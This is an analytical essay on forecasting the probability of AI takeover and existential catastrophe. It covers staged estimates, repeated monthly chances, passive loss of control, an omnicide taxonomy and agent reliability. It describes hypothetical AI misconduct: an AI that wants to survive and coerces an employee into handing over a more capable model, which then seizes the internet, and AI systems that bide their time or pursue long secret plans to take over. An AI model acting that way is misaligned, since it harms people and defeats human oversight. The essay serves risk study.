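Picking the answers independently causes another problem. A person who thinks alignment is hard may also expect people to struggle to contain a misaligned AI, but the computer picks those two answers separately. Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Suppose there were only two respondents, a pessimist who answered 90% to all six questions and an optimist who answered 50% to all six. Their own forecasts would be 53% and 1.6%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 12%.

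The geometric mean depends only on how people answered each question, so it is 9% whether the computer mixes different people's answers or keeps each person's answers together. Keeping them together would not support the 1.6% figure. It would change the spread, and it would raise the ordinary average if people who were pessimistic about one question tended to be pessimistic about the others.

The survey includes a more direct test of the multiple-stage fallacy, because Bates also asked people for the overall probability. Their average answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the averages for each stage. Among the experts it was 39.1%, compared with 29.6%. Multiplying lowered the estimate by about a fifth in the whole group and about a quarter among the experts. This is a much smaller drop than Yudkowsky's examples might suggest, although people who answer both kinds of question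 in one survey may make their answers consistent. The drop could also come from averaging each stage separately, which breaks up related answers as the random picking does.

### Christiano's direct judgement

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described takeover as a whole as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", according to Constantin. He said that he was speaking as a private citizen and that the figure would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions.

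His estimates are higher over longer periods. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports an estimate of nearly 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can.

A direct judgement avoids the problem of too many stages, but it must still be consistent with the chain rule. If a takeover within a year would require the superintelligence to which Christiano gives a one in three chance of existing by then, his two figures imply:

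P(takeover given superintelligence) ≈ 0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 30%

That 30% has to cover motive, opportunity and success together. The figure is rough, because the 10% may allow for some slowing down and the one in three does not. A sceptic who accepts the one in three but puts the chance of takeover within a year at 1% must believe superintelligence would lead to takeover only about 3% of the time.

Patel's summary of the interview helps explain why Christiano's figure is so much higher than that. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution while rapidly improving AI.

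We can learn little about which method is better by comparing Christiano's 10% with Carlsmith's original 5%. Carlsmith wrote in 2021, when he saw a 35% chance that nobody would be able to build powerful planners even by 2070. Christiano had five more years of evidence and expects far greater abilities very soon. Both men also work mostly among people who worry about AI. Carlsmith says this about himself and expects it to distort his judgement in ways that are hard to correct. The same influence can distort a direct estimate, and outsiders would find it harder to see where.

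### Rules for a sound staged estimate

The errors in these estimates suggest some practical rules for anyone who wants to multiply stages.

1. Define the event, the deadline and the AI systems involved before choosing any numbers. Takeover within a year, catastrophe by 2070 and catastrophe at any time after the invention of advanced AI are different events.
2. Before estimating a stage, write down the most likely explanation for how the earlier stages came about. If ordinary training has failed to align a system, for example, decide what that failure implies about more advanced methods.
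3. If one fact would change several stages, such as very rapid progress in AI, estimate the whole chain with it and without it, then take the weighted average.
4. Use a probability such as 97% or 3% when the evidence supports it. If two stages are so closely linked that the second almost always follows the first, combine them.
5. Estimate the paths that skip a stage and add them, taking care not to count any future twice.
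6. Estimate the total directly as well, and write out what avoiding a takeover would require. If the answers disagree, find the stage responsible before changing any numbers.
7. When several people contribute, multiply each person's own answers first. Use the ordinary average of the results if the aim is a probability, and publish the spread beside it.
8. When a stage comes true, re-estimate all the later ones using what people have learned about how and when it happened.

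## Repeated chances and other routes to catastrophe

The probability of catastrophe can be high even if an AI system is unlikely to have means, motive and opportunity together at any one moment. A longer period gives the system more chances, and some routes to catastrophe don't require any system or team to have all three.

### Thirty-six months of chances

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is both able and willing to take over, and a 2% chance each month that it has an opportunity. If these are independent, the probability that all three conditions hold in a given month is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%.

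Over 36 months, the answer depends on how long the conditions last. If ability and motive persist, as they might in a model that a company keeps running, the system gets 36 chances in the 10% of futures where it is dangerous:

0.1 × (1 − 0.98^36) ≈ 0.052

That is about 5.2%. Now suppose that ability and motive change at random each month, as though the company kept replacing the model with an unrelated one. Every month then brings a new 0.2% chance, and the total is about 7%:

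1 − (1 − 0.002)^36 ≈ 0.070

The total probability of takeover is lower when ability and motive persist, because several opportunities often fall in the same possible future, where one would have been enough for a takeover. If opportunity persists as well, extra time does not raise the probability. This would be the case if a company's defences either had a hole from the start or never developed one.

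| Period | All three persist | Only ability and motive persist | None persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 36 months | 0.2% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| 120 months | 0.2% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

If ability and motive persist, the total probability cannot exceed 10%, however long the system runs. Real systems probably fall between these cases, since companies replace their models often but train the new ones in similar ways. An attempt could also fail, and if people noticed, the odds would change in every later month.

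The same arithmetic matters for regulation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that the US government could limit how much existential risk each AI company creates, for example to less than 1% a month. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that a constant 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year. By the same formula, it reaches 30% over three years. If five companies were all at the limit and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 45%.

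### What changes the monthly chance

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), objects to treating AI risk as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. The 2% monthly chance of an opportunity could change. If ability and motive persist and better safeguards halve that chance each year, to 1% and then 0.5%, the three-year total falls from 5.2% to 3.5%. If companies deploy the system more widely and the chance doubles each year, to 4% and then 8%, the total rises to 8.2%.

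Months without a takeover are also evidence about whether a system is dangerous. In the example where ability and motive persist, 36 such months lower the probability that the system is able and willing from 10% to about 5%, because a dangerous system would probably have found an opportunity by then. This assumes that it would have used its first opportunity and succeeded. If it was waiting for better odds, the same 36 months would be much weaker evidence.

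A good record can also make people careless. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a language model to generate about 250 ways control of an AI system could fail, then grouped them into about 30 types. In one type, the people or software in charge stop checking a system's output because the system has performed well.

Growing capability could raise the monthly chance of catastrophe much faster than carelessness could. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI development, has a baseline in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% if nobody slows down. Three quarters of the accumulated hazard comes in the last three months. This implies about a 29% chance of catastrophe before those months and about a 65% chance during them if the world gets that far. Anyone who extrapolated from the earlier months would badly underestimate the danger.

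Gan's model also starts from a 75% risk, a judgement he takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Paul Christiano's estimates also suggest a rising risk. If the risk is 10% in the first year and nearly 50% over three years, each of the two later years must carry about 25%, although the two estimates may assume different precautions.

Safety research has the opposite effect. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of it cuts the hazard from every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan considers a limit of close to 1% a month, and in his scenario the hazard from the final model is about 57 times that without any protection. Getting below the limit takes at least 17 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. But Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

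Some of the risk doesn't build up month by month. Bostrom distinguishes *state risk*, which comes from being in a dangerous situation and grows with time, from *step risk*, which comes from a dangerous change. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of the first superintelligence as a step risk, because soon afterwards either a catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence can prevent later ones. If that step carries a 5% risk, the risk is the same whether the first superintelligence takes one year or three to create.

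A system already in use poses a state risk, which accumulates over time, because it has repeated opportunities to take over. Gan points out that slowing development leaves the world exposed to each model for longer but doesn't change the step risk of introducing the next one, unless people use the time to learn how to make that step safer. During a pause, only the state risk continues. A forecaster should add up the monthly risk from systems in use and count the risk from each new model once.

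### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control of AI systems passively, without the systems having a motive for takeover and without a fight. After handing decisions to AI systems, people may stop checking those decisions because, as Bengio explains, they are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. This concern is based partly on research into *automation bias*, the tendency to rely complacently on recommendations from automated systems. Passive loss of control only requires an AI system to be good enough that people prefer its decisions to their own.

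Suppose a country's banks, hospitals and power companies come to rely on AI. Each keeps the right to switch its system off, but after 20 years nearly everyone who could do the work without it has retired. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. They count this as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Backup systems and staff who still know how to do the work can keep recovery possible.

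*Gradual disempowerment* is a broader version of this worry, in which AI displaces people from the economy, politics and culture until they can no longer steer any of them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests how it might begin. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants. If these human-AI teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values before any AI acts alone.

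*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar route, in which capable AI comes into widespread use and people lose their jobs and can't afford the basics. Much of the protection against this has to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Making a particular model less inclined to seek power would help little.

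*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progresses without interruption or challenge. The objection is serious because people who lose their jobs can still vote, strike and demand a share of the wealth, and a slow process gives them years to do it. Passive loss of control therefore also requires several conditions to hold together. Reliance on AI has to spread, the alternatives have to disappear, and every attempt to reverse course has to fail. But there may be no single event alarming enough to make people act, and a company or country that gave up AI on its own could fall behind its competitors.

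### Harm without an agent

An AI system can contribute to a catastrophe without being an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions to achieve an aim. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argued that AI could threaten humanity's existence without matching human ability in every area, let alone being superintelligent. A program that only produces text or predictions can do great harm if people or other software act on its output. For example, if a missile-warning program mistook a satellite launch for an attack, a government might retaliate before anyone noticed the error.

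A limited system can also cause serious harm because of where people use it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a power failure could disrupt communications, which would slow repairs and prolong the blackout. Switching off the AI that caused the first failure would not restore the power.

Accidents like these don't need a motive, but few of them could end humanity's control over its future. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, because people live in different places and circumstances, and some could adapt. Anyone who claims that an accident would cause extinction has to explain why efforts to contain it, survive it and adapt to it would all fail. An accident that causes an existential catastrophe is therefore less likely than a serious accident.

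### Who intends the killing?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which AI leads to "omnicide", the death of all or almost all humans, by who, if anyone, intended to kill. It includes a story for each category.

| Who intends to kill | How almost everyone dies |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots dominate the economy and politics, solar panels replace farms, and people starve |
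| States | Automated drone fleets retaliate against each other until a border conflict becomes a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting governments releases a lethal pathogen |
| Individuals | Terrorists use simulated worlds to rehearse a global attack |
| An AI itself | AI systems win a war, build an economy that doesn't need people, and kill the survivors |

The five categories cover every possible omnicide, and only the last requires an AI with its own intent to kill. Evidence that AI systems will never have such an intent would not rule out the other four.

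However, an intent to kill is different from a motive for takeover. In the story about states, nobody wants humanity to die. Critch and Tsimerman still call the deaths intentional because the fighting began with an intent to kill some people, much as a court may treat a bystander's death as murder if the killer aimed at someone else. The drones only follow rules that people gave them, so the deaths are an accident on the AI's part.

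The robots in the first story gain political power and kill people who violently resist, though they don't set out to exterminate anyone. That could count as an AI takeover even though Critch and Tsimerman classify the deaths as unintentional. A forecaster therefore can't treat the probability of the last category as the probability of takeover, because the other four can include takeovers too. None of the five categories covers a takeover that leaves people alive.

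The story about AI's own intent also shows how one system can supply the motive for a takeover and another most of the means. A social media AI wants to survive but lacks general skills. It uses a robot to bribe and frighten an employee of another company into handing over a copy of a more capable AI. It then asks the copy to take over the internet, and the copy does so.

Critch and Tsimerman aim to answer people who hear warnings about extinction and ask how it could happen. They don't estimate how likely any of this is. Each story requires many things to happen together, so it is much less likely than the category it illustrates. Doubting that robots would win elections, for example, is a reason to doubt that story, but a much weaker reason to doubt unintentional extinction in general.

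### Reliability and slower harm

Skorburg thinks the gap between what AI can do and how reliably it does it protects people from a takeover for now, but he expects the same gap to make slower harm more likely. He shows how much reliability depends on what counts as success. A model that completes a task 80% of the time has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 41% chance of succeeding all four times. In one test on real tax work, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt but only 29% on five attempts in a row.

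A takeover might require an AI to run a criminal organisation for years without getting caught, or to behave well for a long time and then manage without human supply chains. A plan with 20 steps that each work 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of working. Skorburg also cites a study of AI agents that businesses use, in which 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

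This is a good reason to doubt that today's agents could carry out a long secret plan, but repeated chances weaken it. If a system could try that 20-step plan once a month without anyone noticing its failures, it would have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in 36 months. It might also check its own work or retry a single step. Unreliability protects people best when they notice a failed attempt and stop the next one, and even Skorburg doesn't expect agents to stay this unreliable.

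Skorburg's larger worry draws on a distinction from Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A *decisive* risk is a single overwhelming event such as a takeover, while an *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually make society less resilient. Climate change builds up similarly, since no single emission matters much but the total does.

Skorburg thinks most ways of making AI reliable involve rebuilding human work around it. A company might standardise its procedures so that agents can follow them, then lose the people and habits it would need to work any other way. He considers extinction very unlikely and a recoverable disaster likely, and thinks the most plausible existential risk comes from handing over work and decisions in ways that are hard to reverse. His measurements show that agents are unreliable, but not that organisations are losing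 the ability to do without them, so they support the claim about takeover better than this one.

### Adding up the routes

To include the alternative paths that Yudkowsky says staged estimates overlook, a forecaster has to add their probabilities and subtract any overlap. For two routes, A and B:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose the probability of an AI takeover is 4% and that of an existential catastrophe by any other route is 5%. If the two are independent, both happen in 0.2% of futures, so the probability of at least one is 4% + 5% − 0.2%, or 8.8%.

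The assumption of independence matters much less here than when multiplying probabilities. The total would be 5% if every future with a takeover also contained another catastrophe, and 9% if none did. So if the two estimates are right, assuming independence can't make the total far wrong.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest avoiding overlap by separating permanent losses that come with a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that happen without one. Suppose accidents and misuse, including people using AI to seize power, have a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and humanity permanently loses its future in 30% of those cases, which gives a 3% chance of permanent loss. If there is also a 2% chance of permanent loss without such a catastrophe, through gradual over-reliance, the total for these routes is 5%.

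Critch and Tsimerman avoid double counting by putting each scenario in the first category that fits. A war that starts between governments and later involves terrorists with their own plan to kill everyone would count only in the category for states. This rule works well for adding probabilities, but it can mislead anyone deciding what to prevent, because the terrorists might have succeeded without the war.

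Routes can also share a condition. Skorburg considers four routes to takeover and argues that all of them need reliable AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI becomes reliable enough, and that if it does, each route independently has a 20% chance of succeeding. Each route then has an overall probability of 2%, and treating the four as independent gives a 7.8% chance that at least one succeeds. The correct figure is 5.9%, because there is a 90% chance that AI is not reliable enough for any of them.

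Listing many routes to catastrophe can make an estimate too high, just as listing many stages can make it too low. Suppose someone lists 20 independent routes and gives each a 2% chance because anything lower feels overconfident. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is then 33%. If the correct figure for each was 0.2%, the overall chance should have been only 4%. Vivid stories can also inflate the estimate, because the same war can be counted separately as a drone accident, a failure of diplomacy and a collapse of infrastructure.

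One safeguard is to estimate the probability of a broad category first, such as all unintentional catastrophes, and then divide it among the routes within that category. When forecasters think of a new route, they should usually give it a share of the existing total rather than raise the total, unless it reveals a danger they overlooked. It also helps to list barriers that could stop several routes, such as a working government or a population that can feed itself without AI.

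The conjunction argument lowers only the probability of an AI takeover, which was 4% in the example. If good evidence that AI systems rarely have a motive cut that figure to 0.4%, the total risk of catastrophe would fall from 8.8% to 5.4%. That tenfold cut would lower the total risk by less than two fifths, because the 5% for other routes doesn't depend on that motive. The 5% might rise if people who no longer feared a takeover handed more decisions to AI and checked fewer of them.
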